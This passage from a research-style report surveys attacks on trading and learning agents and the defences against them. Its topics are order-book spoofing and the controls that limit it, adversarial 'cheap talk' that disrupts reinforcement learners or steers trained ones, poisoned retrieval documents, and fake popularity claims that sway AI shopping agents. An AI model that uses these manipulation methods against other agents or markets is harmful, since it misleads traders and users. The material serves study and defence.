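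Cloaking did more harm than good in the market with large shocks. Spoofing did little damage there, so cloaking had little to fix. The underlying value also moved so fast that a hidden order was often out of date by the time it appeared. With four levels hidden, every trader stopped learning from the order book, and surplus fell by about 2,000, or nearly 5%. Something similar happened in one equilibrium of the medium market. In these simulations, traders lost several times more when they all stopped using the order book than they ever lost to the spoofer.

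A spoofer can try to find the hidden bids by posting a probe, which is a bid for one unit at a price above the visible bids. If the probe outbids the hidden best bid, the exchange hides the probe and shows the honest bid, and the spoofer can then place its fake order behind it. However, the probe reveals nothing if its price is too low, and if its price is too high it may trade, leaving the spoofer with a unit it did not want. The best bid may also change before the spoofer can place the fake order.

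In each of the ten equilibria that Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman examined, some version of probing earned more than the exploiter's usual strategy. But the most cautious version needed 5 to 19 attempts in a single time step, and so many orders and cancellations would make the spoofer easier to notice. The boldest version failed in half the equilibria. Profits also varied erratically with small changes in the settings, so a spoofer would find it hard to choose good settings in advance. They concluded that the effort and risk of probing exceed the gains, which is a little more reassuring than their results.

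There is some evidence from the Korea Exchange that disclosure rules affect spoofing. The exchange used to publish the total quantity of all buy orders and all sell orders, however far they were from the market price, so traders could inflate the totals with orders that had almost no chance of trading. It later stopped publishing the totals and began showing orders at more price levels. In *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) found that spoofers made substantial extra profits, and that spoof orders became drastically less frequent after the change.

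The Korean reform removed the information that was easiest to fake, whereas cloaking hides the orders at the best prices, which are the most likely to trade. In *The More Transparent, the Better?*, Khil, Park and Shin studied four changes that let traders on the same exchange see more information before trading. Investors cancelled fewer orders afterwards, but the improvement in liquidity was not statistically significant.

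### Ignoring one price level

Cloaking requires the exchange's cooperation and affects every trader. A trader can also protect itself by leaving one price level out of its own calculations. Wang and colleagues measured what this would cost learners in markets without spoofing and, separately, what a spoofer could earn from ordinary learners by placing fake orders at different depths.

| Average payoff | Small shocks | Medium shocks | Large shocks |
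|---|---|---|---|
| Learner using the whole book | 658 | 655 | 649 |
| Learner ignoring the best level | 650 | 645 | 641 |
| Learner ignoring the second or third level | 658 | 655 | 649 |
| Exploiter that does not spoof | 483 | 295 | 253 |
| Fake orders just behind the best bid | 525 | 356 | 295 |
| Fake orders just behind the second-best bid | 494 | 312 | 264 |
| Fake orders just behind the third-best bid | 488 | 299 | 268 |

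Learners that ignored the best prices lost 8 to 10 points out of about 650. Ignoring the second or third level caused no measurable loss, presumably because the best prices and recent trades contained much the same information.

The spoofer earned the most by placing fake orders one tick below the best bid, and a trader can avoid these by ignoring orders at the second-best price. Prices move in whole ticks, so no bid can fall between the best bid and the fake order. The fake order is always at the second-best price, even after the spoofer moves it to follow the best bid.

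A fixed discount fails in cheap talk because a sender who knows about it can exaggerate more without penalty. But a spoofer who knows that traders ignore the second level faces a drawback wherever it moves its order. If it moves behind the second-best bid, spoofing adds 11 to 17 points to its profit instead of 42 to 61, and if it moves up to the best bid, it may have to buy the units.

Ignoring the second level of the book also worked as a defence when traders could choose their strategies. In the market with small shocks, spoofing reduced combined surplus from about 42,100 to 41,690 in the equilibrium where every trader learned from the whole book with the longer of two memories. In another equilibrium, where every trader ignored the second level, surplus was about 42,120 with the spoofer still active. But the equilibrium in which nobody ignored that level also remained stable, so traders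 might not adopt the defence on their own. The spoofer also stayed one tick behind the best bid in these runs, so they don't show how well the defence works once spoofers adapt to it.

Wang and colleagues tried another correction, in which the learner calculates its price as usual and then shifts it by a random amount. Traders earned much less when they held out for better prices, as a buyer might do if it suspected that prices were inflated. Profits rose, even without a spoofer, when buyers offered a little more and sellers asked a little less. The standard formula sets bids too low and asks too high because it accounts only for the current order, not for later chances to trade.

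With a spoofer in the market, these more generous traders were still misled at first, but prices returned to normal faster. One likely reason is that they traded more often, and each trade gave them fresh evidence. The offsets improved trading in general but gave only weak protection against spoofing. In the market with large shocks, spoofing still reduced surplus from about 42,200 to 41,840 in one equilibrium and 41,520 in another. Traders that used offsets and ignored the second level did roughly as well with a spoofer as without one.

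### What the order book is worth in real markets

These simulations suggest that a trader can ignore parts of the book cheaply, but their traders also get regular readings of the underlying value. To see how much real order books reveal, Nandi and colleagues used data for five Nasdaq stocks from 21 June 2012. They calculated the order imbalance at the three best prices on each side:

imbalance = (quantity to buy − quantity to sell) ÷ (quantity to buy + quantity to sell)

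The imbalance ranges from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers. They then estimated how much the price moved over the next second for each unit of imbalance, measured in half-spreads. A half-spread is half the gap between the best bid and the best ask, which is roughly what a trader pays to trade immediately.

| Stock | Predicted movement per unit of imbalance | 95% interval |
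|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.016 | −0.005 to 0.037 |
| Apple | 0.018 | −0.003 to 0.039 |
| Amazon | 0.032 | 0.015 to 0.049 |
| Intel | 0.35 | 0.29 to 0.42 |
| Microsoft | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.57 |

When buyers of Microsoft wanted three times as many shares as sellers were offering, the imbalance was 0.5, which predicted a rise of 0.24 half-spreads. The same imbalance in Apple predicted a rise of 0.009 half-spreads, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

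The contrast depends partly on the unit of measurement. Apple, Amazon and Google had spreads of several cents, while Intel and Microsoft usually had a spread of one cent. The predicted price movements were similar in cents, from 0.13 for Apple to 0.24 for Microsoft, but a fraction of a cent matters less to a trader paying several cents to trade at once. Traders therefore lose less by ignoring the order book in stocks with wide spreads. The book is more useful to honest traders where spreads are narrow, so spoofers also have more to exploit there.

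For Intel and Microsoft, the predicted movement per unit of imbalance was about twice as large when calculated from three price levels as from the best one alone. This hints that ignoring the second level might reduce accuracy more in real markets than in the 2021 simulation, but the size of the slope alone doesn't show how much accuracy a trader would lose, and the data cover a single day in 2012. In Nasdaq data from 2023, Apple's order book was a strong predictor of who would trade next.

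Ignoring the order book also hurts an agent more if it trades quickly. *Instantaneous order impact and high-frequency strategy optimization in limit order books* (2017) reports that imbalance strongly predicts the next two changes in the mid-price (the midpoint between the best bid and ask) and almost nothing after that. An agent that buys shares to hold for months therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring the book, while one that trades every few seconds would miss much of what it can know about the next price.

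### Limiting how much one trader can display

A broker or exchange can also leave the order book visible but limit how much one trader can display in it. Limiting the size of each order isn't enough, because a trader can split a large order into small ones. Nandi and colleagues therefore capped the total quantity a trader could display on one side of the book. They tested a strict cap equal to the typical quantity that others displayed at the best price, and a looser cap of twice that quantity.

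They ran each manipulative strategy in a market where displayed orders moved the price and again in one where they did not. The difference between the two results is what the strategy gained by moving the price. When they compared the best strategies their searches found, the looser cap reduced this gain by about 37% to 44% and the stricter cap by 59% to 67%. The strategies mostly lost money overall, because they paid the spread whenever they traded, so the gain usually meant a smaller loss.

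Caps may work less well in real markets. When only orders close to the best price could move the market, the looser cap removed at most 24% of the gain, and in one setting it removed none. Another test used ABIDES, a separate simulator in which the reactions of more than 1,100 trading programs determine the price. Fake orders totalling six times the normal quantity moved the price no further within one second than ones equal to the normal quantity. If real traders react in the same way, a spoofer can stay under the cap and lose little.

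The looser cap had no measurable effect on a small market maker or on programs that bought a large amount gradually. A market maker that left its orders in place for longer lost 31% of its trading volume, but its profit did not change measurably. The stricter cap almost completely shut out two larger market makers. One of them quoted 12 units at a time, which exceeded its allowance of about 10.

A cap can also make a monitoring system look better than it is. One detector looked for groups of orders totalling at least three times the normal quantity. Once a cap limited traders to twice the normal quantity, that detector could never raise an alert, whatever the traders intended, so a lack of alerts would not prove good behaviour.

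The researchers also gave the language models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks. Neither produced a pattern that met the rules' definition of spoofing. They triggered alerts only by accidentally trading with their own orders, which the controls prevented. As a market maker, Sonnet traded about 15% less under the full set of controls. Only 9 of its 89 rejected orders hit the cap, while 63 broke a rule against quoting at more than two prices on one side.

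The control that harmed honest traders most was a limit on cancellations. Once a trader had placed at least 20 orders, the limit blocked new ones if the trader had cancelled more than 90% of its orders in the past half hour. With this limit and the looser cap in force, a large market maker traded 75% less in an hour than it did without controls. In shorter sessions with the two tested separately, the cancellation limit caused most of the drop.

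### Fees for cancelling

Some legal scholars and economists have proposed a fee for cancelling orders. According to Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, the main objections are that such fees discourage honest liquidity providers and may slow a market's recovery after a crash. A market maker earns a small margin on each trade and has to revise its prices whenever the market moves. If every revision costs money, it must charge a wider spread or revise less often and risk trading at outdated prices. A spoofer may need only a few large cancellations for each profitable trade, so a flat fee could cost honest traders more than spoofers, the reverse of what Spence's condition for an informative signal requires.

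An exchange can charge only for cancellations that don't benefit other traders. According to The TRADE's *Norwegian bourse seeks to limit order cancellations*, the Oslo exchange introduced a fee for members that placed more than 70 orders for each trade. The count mainly covered orders that traders cancelled or changed within one second without improving the price or quantity on offer. Orders that stayed in the book for some time were exempt.

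Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that the number of orders per trade fell in Oslo after the fee was introduced, while spreads, volatility and the quantity on offer hardly changed. Liquidity had worsened after Italy and Canada introduced similar rules. Jørgensen and colleagues think Oslo avoided this because its fee was designed to encourage traders to supply liquidity.

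Evidence from India complicates that explanation. Regulators there twice introduced a fee on high order-to-trade ratios. *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, by Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, found that the fee improved market quality when it applied to all orders but had little effect when it applied only to some. A broad fee therefore does not always drive liquidity away.

These studies measured market quality, so they don't show whether the fees reduced spoofing. The ratio of orders to trades is also a crude way to identify spoofers. In the *TradeGauntlet* simulations, a similar measure flagged 76% of the manipulative sessions, but it also flagged 22 of the honest large market maker's 100 sessions.

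### Minimum resting times

An exchange could instead make traders wait a minimum time before cancelling an order. A spoofer's fake order might then be filled if the price moved towards it during that time. In *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022) tested spoofers with different reaction times in a simulated market. Fast spoofers profited, while slow ones could lose heavily because other traders filled their outdated fake orders. This fits the earlier finding that a spoofer earned less when it could update its orders less often.

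Honest market makers would face the same risk whenever news broke before they were allowed to cancel, so they would have to bid lower or for smaller quantities.

Supporters can reply that very short-lived orders contribute little to the market. *Two Price Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2021) reports that 76% of limit orders lasted less than ten seconds but added almost nothing to the total quantity in the book. This is only a partial answer, because even a small order at the best price can narrow the spread for the next trader.

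A fake order behind a large honest bid can safely stay there for as long as that bid remains. A short minimum time would catch some spoofers in a fast-moving market, but it might have to be much longer in a calm one. For the same reason, an agent that simply trusted older orders more would still be vulnerable to a spoofer who could safely leave a fake order in place.

### Periodic auctions

In a periodic auction, also known as a call auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes all the matching ones together. Liu and colleagues compared continuous trading with auctions held every 10 time steps. The spoofer kept bids for 200 units one tick behind the best bid. These are the results for 200 traders and a fairly unstable underlying value:

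| Average result | Continuous trading | Periodic auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest trader's surplus without a spoofer | 6,420 | 6,417 |
| Honest trader's surplus with a spoofer | 6,049 | 6,739 |
| Spoofer's surplus | 6,664 | −20,796 |
| Fake units that traded | 3.2 | 1,457 |

In continuous trading, the spoofer could see the best bid change and move its orders in time. With auctions, the published book did not change between auctions, so the spoofer's fake bids went stale and other traders sold to it at too high a price. When traders could choose their own strategies, 18% to 29% of them spoofed under continuous trading with 200 traders, and none did under auctions.

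Auctions also force honest traders to leave their orders in place without seeing what others are doing, which might discourage them from offering to trade. But the exchange executes everyone's orders together, so a fast trader gains little by reaching an outdated order first. In the simulation, honest traders did about as well under auctions as under continuous trading even when there was no spoofer, but it left out dedicated market makers, who are the most likely to be discouraged.

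The results for the market as a whole are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that auction traders realized 77% of possible gains without spoofing and 60% with it. Yet total surplus rose, because the honest traders together gained more than the spoofer lost. The share may have fallen because the spoofer's large orders increased the gains that counted as possible.

The spoofer's strategy was also designed for continuous trading. A spoofer that adapted to auctions might do better, especially on an exchange that publishes an expected price while it collects orders, because the spoofer could influence that price and cancel just before the auction. An exchange can make this riskier by ending each auction at a random moment. In the simulation, random intervals with the same average length increased the spoofer's loss from 20,796 to 22,267, and the average honest trader's surplus rose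 slightly, from 6,739 to 6,874.

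## Meaningless messages that disrupt a learning agent

The traders in the order-book simulations weighed orders by rules that researchers had written. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) found that an agent that learns its own rule from experience can fail badly even when the signal contains no new information and the agent gains nothing by responding to it.

Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. The program's policy is its current rule for choosing an action in each situation.

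### What the adversary can do

At each step, the environment is in some state s. In the task Cartpole, for example, the state consists of the position and speed of a cart and the angle and speed of a pole balanced on it. The agent, called the victim, chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and returns a reward R(s, a). The victim tries to maximise its expected total reward, where later rewards count for slightly less.

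The adversary picks a function f that assigns a message to every state. The victim then sees the pair (s, f(s)) instead of s alone. For any two messages m and m′:

P(s′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, m′, a) and R(s, m, a) = R(s, m′, a)

The message has no effect on what happens next or on the reward. The victim still sees the whole state, so the adversary can't hide anything. The adversary also can't see the victim's actions or internal settings. The function is deterministic and stays fixed while the victim trains.

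The adversary's message depends only on a state the victim already sees, so unlike the sender in most cheap-talk games, the adversary has no private information to convey. Once the victim has accounted for that state, the message has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for any claim about the world, so the victim should give it zero weight.

Lu and colleagues suggest several real-world channels of this kind, including billboards in the background of driving footage, tags on content in recommender systems, and trading orders far from the market price.

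### Two reasons to expect no harm

The simplest kind of learner keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of state and message. The paper's first proposition is that the adversary can't influence such a learner if each state's entries start out the same for every message.

Suppose the adversary sends "red" in state 1 and "blue" in state 2. The victim then uses only the table entries for (1, red) and (2, blue). If the adversary swapped the colours, the victim would use (1, blue) and (2, red) instead, but it would start from the same values and update them in the same way, so the messages only relabel the rows of the table.

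Under the second proposition, any learner that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy in every environment of this general type will still find one when an adversary adds messages, and will earn as much reward as it would have without them. Adding a message only makes the description of the state longer, and the best possible reward is the same because the messages don't affect it. But the proposition doesn't limit how long learning takes, so an adversary may still slow it down.

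Both results assume that the adversary uses the same function throughout. If a table-based victim first encounters (1, blue) after training, it uses an entry that it never updated. Likewise, a policy that was optimal in training can do anything on combinations that never came up.

### How a useless input does damage

Tables are impractical when there are many possible states, so most agents use a neural network instead. The network computes its output from all its inputs, using the same weights for every state. This lets it handle states it has never seen, but it also means that an update for one state changes the output for others.

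A program with three weights can show the problem. Suppose it should output 1 in state A and −1 in state B. It has one weight for each state and one for the message, and its output is the weight for the current state plus the message times the message weight. All weights start at zero. Each correction changes a weight by a tenth of the error times that weight's input.

If the message is always 0, a correction in state A moves the output there from 0 to 0.1 and does not change the output in B. If the message is always 3, the same correction raises the weight for A to 0.1 and the message weight to 0.3. The output in A is then 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1, which is right, but the output in B has risen to 0.9. Correcting B then lowers the output in A to −0.71.

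With enough corrections, this small program settles on the right outputs and a message weight of zero. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning isn't generally guaranteed to do the same. The victims in the experiments also rescaled their inputs, so the adversary couldn't succeed just by sending large numbers and had to find a harmful pattern.

Lu and colleagues looked for this kind of interference in Cartpole. They divided the victims' experience into ten groups, from the earliest moments of an attempt to the latest, and compared the updates each group produced. Updates from early and late moments worked against each other when the messages came from the adversary, but reinforced each other when the messages came from an ally trying to help.

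### Training the adversary

The adversary learns in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a new victim trains from scratch while the message function stays fixed. In the outer loop, the adversary tries many slightly altered functions, scores each by how well the victim did over its whole training run, and moves towards those that scored better. This requires no access to a victim's internals.

In Cartpole, Lu and colleagues trained about 8.4 million victims over 1,024 rounds, which took two hours on four graphics processors. The longest experiment took 20 hours. An attacker would need a fast simulation of the task and a good idea of how the victim learns. That is feasible for a small control problem, but nobody could retrain a large language model millions of times to find the right messages.

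Lu and colleagues compared their adversary with one based on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), an earlier method that updates the adversary while a single victim is learning. The RARL adversary used the same channel but had more freedom, since it could change its messages over time, add randomness and train directly against its victim. It still did less damage, and the victim eventually learned to ignore it. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that RARL does not account for how a message will affect the victim's later learning.

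### Learning impaired and learning helped

The main experiments used four tasks: Cartpole, Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright), Reacher (moving a robot arm to a target) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The messages ranged from two numbers in Cartpole to 32 in Breakout, where the state has 400 numbers. For comparison, some victims received only zeros and others received messages from a fixed random function.

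Victims that trained with the adversary's messages did far worse than both comparison groups. Longer messages did little additional damage in Cartpole. Victims that trained with an ally learned faster than the comparison groups. In Cartpole, the ally's messages helped more than the raw outputs of a trained agent, which are effectively hints about what to do.

The adversary can disrupt the agent without an extra channel. Cartpole can be solved with only two of its four normal inputs, and altering the two redundant ones did about as much harm as adding messages. Altering all the inputs did far more, because the adversary could then make different states look alike.

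The correct weight for the messages was zero, and these victims had every incentive to ignore them, but they did not learn to do so in the training they had. A reward measures how well an action turned out, but doesn't identify which input led to a bad choice. A designer therefore can't assume that a learner will discover on its own that a channel is worthless.

### Steering a trained agent

In other experiments, the adversary tried to control victims after they had finished training. It used one message function during training and another afterwards, and the outer loop tuned the two together. In Reacher, the victim learned to move the arm to a blue circle. The adversary then tried to use only messages to make it reach for a yellow circle at a random position. In Cartpole, the adversary tried to make the victim move the cart to a chosen place, and in Pendulum, to make it hold the pendulum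 at a chosen angle.

The adversary had never practised on the victim it faced, but it did nearly as well as a program that controlled the cart, pendulum or arm directly, because the victims had learned from the training messages to associate certain messages with certain movements. In Reacher, victims that had trained with random messages were harder to steer, even for an adversary that had practised on them. In Pendulum, the planted associations gave the later messages a wide range of effects, and ten separately trained victims responded to them in almost the same way.

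Neither proposition rules out this attack, because the messages change after training. The attack also combines the two kinds of deception described earlier, because the adversary first corrupts what the agent learns and then exploits this when the agent makes decisions.

### Removing the channel

Lu and colleagues recommend that designers use their knowledge of the task to remove inputs that outsiders could control. Removing a useless channel does almost no harm. In Pendulum, victims with no channel learned about as well as those that received zeros, although random messages surprisingly helped a little.

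This remedy assumes that the designer can tell which inputs an adversary can control and the agent doesn't need. Software that searches for irrelevant inputs may miss the adversary's messages, because they depend on the state and so contain task-relevant information. Many real channels, such as order books, also mix fakes with information the agent needs. Lu and colleagues suggest guarding against steering by watching for inputs unlike those seen in training.

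### Training against an adversary

In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested defences for agents that benefit from each other's messages. In one task, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell each other where they have seen it. In another, ten distributors share what their customers ordered so that each can stock the right products. An attacker replaces some of the messages one agent receives.

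One defence was adversarial training, in which the researchers alternately trained an attacker that controlled two messages and an agent that had to cope with it. The resulting agents were no more robust than agents without a defence. Under strong attacks, both kinds sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. According to Sun and colleagues, adversarial training works better against small changes to an input, but this attacker could replace whole messages.

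In the RARL comparison, the victim did learn to ignore its adversary, which seems more encouraging. But ignoring a channel is right only if the channel is worthless, and resisting a weak adversary doesn't show that the victim would resist the stronger one. Adversarial training assumes that the attacks in training resemble those the agent will meet later.

### Deciding from subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues' own defence, Ablated Message Ensemble, limits how many of the agent's calculations a fake message can enter.

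1. During training, the agent sees only k randomly chosen messages at a time, all of them genuine.
2. In use, it works out what it would do for every possible subset of k messages.
3. It takes the most common answer if it is choosing from a list of actions, or the median if the action is a number, such as a speed.

For the median, the guarantee requires that more than half of the subsets contain no fakes. With eight messages, the share of clean subsets is:

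| Fake messages | Subsets of one | Subsets of two | Subsets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 21 of 28 | 35 of 56 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 15 of 28 | 20 of 56 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 28 | 10 of 56 |

An agent that expects up to two fakes can therefore use pairs but not triples. If more than half of the pairs are clean, the median lies between the lowest and highest actions from clean pairs. For example, if clean pairs give speeds between 40 and 50 mph, the agent will drive at a speed in that range, whatever the fakes contain.

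The rule for choosing from a list is stricter. If two of eight messages are fake, 13 of the 28 possible pairs include a fake, so the winning action needs at least 14 votes to guarantee that at least one came from a pair of genuine messages. This shows only that genuine messages could have led to the action, which may still be a bad one.

In both tasks, agents that used pairs did about as well with one or two fakes as with none. With three fakes, the guarantee no longer applied, but the agents using pairs still did better than the others. Larger subsets improved performance when there was no attack but weakened the defence. The agent has to calculate 28 or 36 actions for each decision. It can save time by sampling only some of the subsets, but this weakens the guarantee.

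The method assumes that fewer than half the messages are corrupted, and in practice the limit is lower when the subsets contain more than one message. A party with enough sybils (fake identities) can exceed that limit. The method also relies on honest senders knowing overlapping facts. If only one of eight senders has seen the food, its message appears in just 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote those 7.

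This defence would not have protected the victims in Lu and colleagues' study. It needs genuine messages during training, but the victims' only source of messages was the adversary, which was already active at that stage.

### Irrelevant text and language models

Large language models also respond to text that should make no difference. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of random made-up words before exam questions. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4, but only because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In one broad exam, accuracy on the tenth of questions with the largest losses fell by an average of 10 points for GPT-5.5 and 26 for GPT-5.4, after a correction for chance. Letting a model reason for longer reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

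In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper model to search for sentences that would make models fail at maths, then tested those sentences on stronger models. The error rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when a problem counted as failed if any of three sentences led to a wrong answer. The sentence that worked best on R1 suggested a wrong answer, so it was not really meaningless. The paper's best-known example, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, did not change R1's error rate in the detailed results, although the summary reports that it more than doubled errors.

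Both studies attack the decisions of trained models, so they don't reproduce Lu and colleagues' attack on learning. But they show that much larger networks haven't learned to fully ignore irrelevant text either.

### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of teaching the small model Qwen3-4B to cope with distracting text. The table shows the model's average score on eleven tests.

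| Method | Random documents | Random chats | Misleading text similar to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for correct answers and for finding the useful source | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The paper gives 55.5 instead of 44.6 for random documents in the last row, but the eleven individual scores don't support that figure.

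Rewarding correct answers helped, and an extra reward for identifying the useful source helped further. The extra reward may help because, as *Adversarial Cheap Talk* suggests, a reward for the outcome alone leaves the learner to work out which inputs mattered. To give the extra reward, the trainer must already know which source is useful, which is easy to arrange in a constructed exercise but harder with data from the open web. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also uses a reward for choosing the context that supports an answer, and reports that adding the same examples to the training data was not enough by itself.

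Fine-tuning made Qwen3-4B worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting skills it already had. But in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues found that training with strong distractors improved performance on artificial maths problems, including kinds not in the training data. So training with distractors can help, but the result depends on the training method and on how broad the tests are.

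### Subsets of documents

Researchers have also adapted the subset defence to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) has the model read documents separately and combines the results. Long answers are hard to combine by vote because two correct answers may use different words.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by voting on documents instead of words. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are consistent, breaking ties in favor of highly ranked documents, and the model writes its final answer from that set. The preference for high ranks resembles commitment weighting, because search engines have long worked to make a high rank difficult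 to fake.

With no defence and no attack, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 77% of one set of questions about current events. Its accuracy fell to 49% when an attacker hid instructions in the top document out of ten. With the defence, it scored 76% without an attack and 70% with one. The main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and that the second model seldom misjudges contradictions. Even then, the guarantee is only that the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks as the number of documents grows.

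*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same majority condition as Sun and colleagues. The system converts eight documents into numerical vectors, compares every subset of three, and bases its answer on the subset closest to the majority. On one set of factual questions, poisoned documents cut the accuracy of the small model Mistral-7B from 61% to 26%. With the defence, accuracy was 60% when there was no attack and 62% under attack, and the attacker's chosen answer appeared 1% of the time.

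The defence was less successful on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. Without an attack, the defence lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 55% to 49%. Poisoning lowered it further, to 37%. With the defence, the newer GPT-5-mini scored 49% on the same questions without an attack and 43% under the same attack, which succeeded 9% of the time.

The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than these results. It limits how far poisoned documents can shift the combined vector, but even a small shift could change the answer. If one of eight documents is poisoned, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean. If two are poisoned, only 20 are clean and the guarantee no longer applies. The tests poisoned 20% of the documents, or between one and two out of eight.

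## Ratings and reviews read by AI shopping agents

OpenAI's Dots are AI agents that can browse the web and make purchases through any account the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). An agent shopping for headphones finds much the same signals as a human shopper, including star ratings, reviews and the seller's own claims about how popular the product is. All of these are easy to fake. One model may also shop for millions of people, so a trick that fools it can affect all of them.

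### How strongly agents react to a rating

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models in a simulated online shop. The study's software, ABxLab, sits between the agent and the website and can alter a page before the agent sees it. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products from the same category, with ratings at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and prices within 50% of each other. ABxLab either left both pages unchanged or added one of ten sentences to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" In later rounds the two products had equal ratings, and then equal prices as well. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 of the original choices.

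The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for five of the models and for people.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
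| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 | −5.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

A higher rating made o4-mini 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product. It made people 5 points more likely to do so, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect was more than 20 points for 15 of the 17 models. The other two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, were influenced more by the order of the pages. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose whichever product it saw first.

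These figures don't prove that the models overestimate how informative ratings are. Suppose an agent thinks the higher-rated product has a 55% chance of being better. Since it can only buy one, it should choose that product every time, and its preference will look absolute even though it only weakly believes the product is better.

But such consistent choices are easier to manipulate, because a product only has to get slightly ahead of its nearest rival. In a follow-up with six models, large gaps in price or rating didn't influence choices much more than small ones. Ratings may also deserve less weight than the models give them, since Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality.

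### Putting a price on a sentence

If either of two sales claims makes an agent choose the product every time, choice rates can't show which claim is stronger. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) therefore measured how much extra an agent would let its user pay for a product with the claim.

1. They took two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them.
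2. They asked the model which product it would recommend to a customer. They did this 24 times for each of six pairs, varying which product came first and which one carried the sentence.
3. They raised the price of the product with the sentence by 2%, then 4%, and so on up to 26%, and asked again at each price.
4. They looked for the premium at which the model chose that product only half the time. If a model chose it 70% of the time at a 12% premium and 40% of the time at 18%, a straight line between the two points would give a premium of 16%.

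At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose headphones whose description called them the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers. It kept preferring them until they cost 12.9% more, or about $17 on a $130 pair. It also almost always chose headphones whose description mentioned a serial number printed on the housing when prices were equal, but a 2% premium cancelled this advantage.

The main results cover seven models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Micro, and two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers dropped an eighth, Nova Pro, because it failed to give a usable answer 21% of the time. They also tested Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They collected the data between June and September 2026, but none of the models were among the strongest available by then. The table gives the premium for headphones, in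 percent, for four of the models.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
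| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0 | 0.3 |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (other product: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |

A seller can claim 100,000 customers as easily as 1,000, but with GPT-4o the bigger claim is worth about sixteen times as much. The study treats every claim as true, but the models had no way to check, so a false claim would presumably have worked just as well.

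Paying extra for a popular product can be reasonable, because real sales figures can be evidence of quality. But the two sentences in the last row of the table state the same fact, since if nine in ten buyers keep a product, one in ten returns it. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, yet GPT-4o would let its user pay 22% more for a product described with the positive wording.

The premiums varied a lot between products. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the claim about 10,000 customers was worth 1.8% overall, but 10% for the median pair and more than 26% for at least one. A high premium can also mean that a model is barely sensitive to price. Nova Micro kept choosing products with the strongest popularity claims at more than double the price, but it also barely reacted to price differences between identical products.

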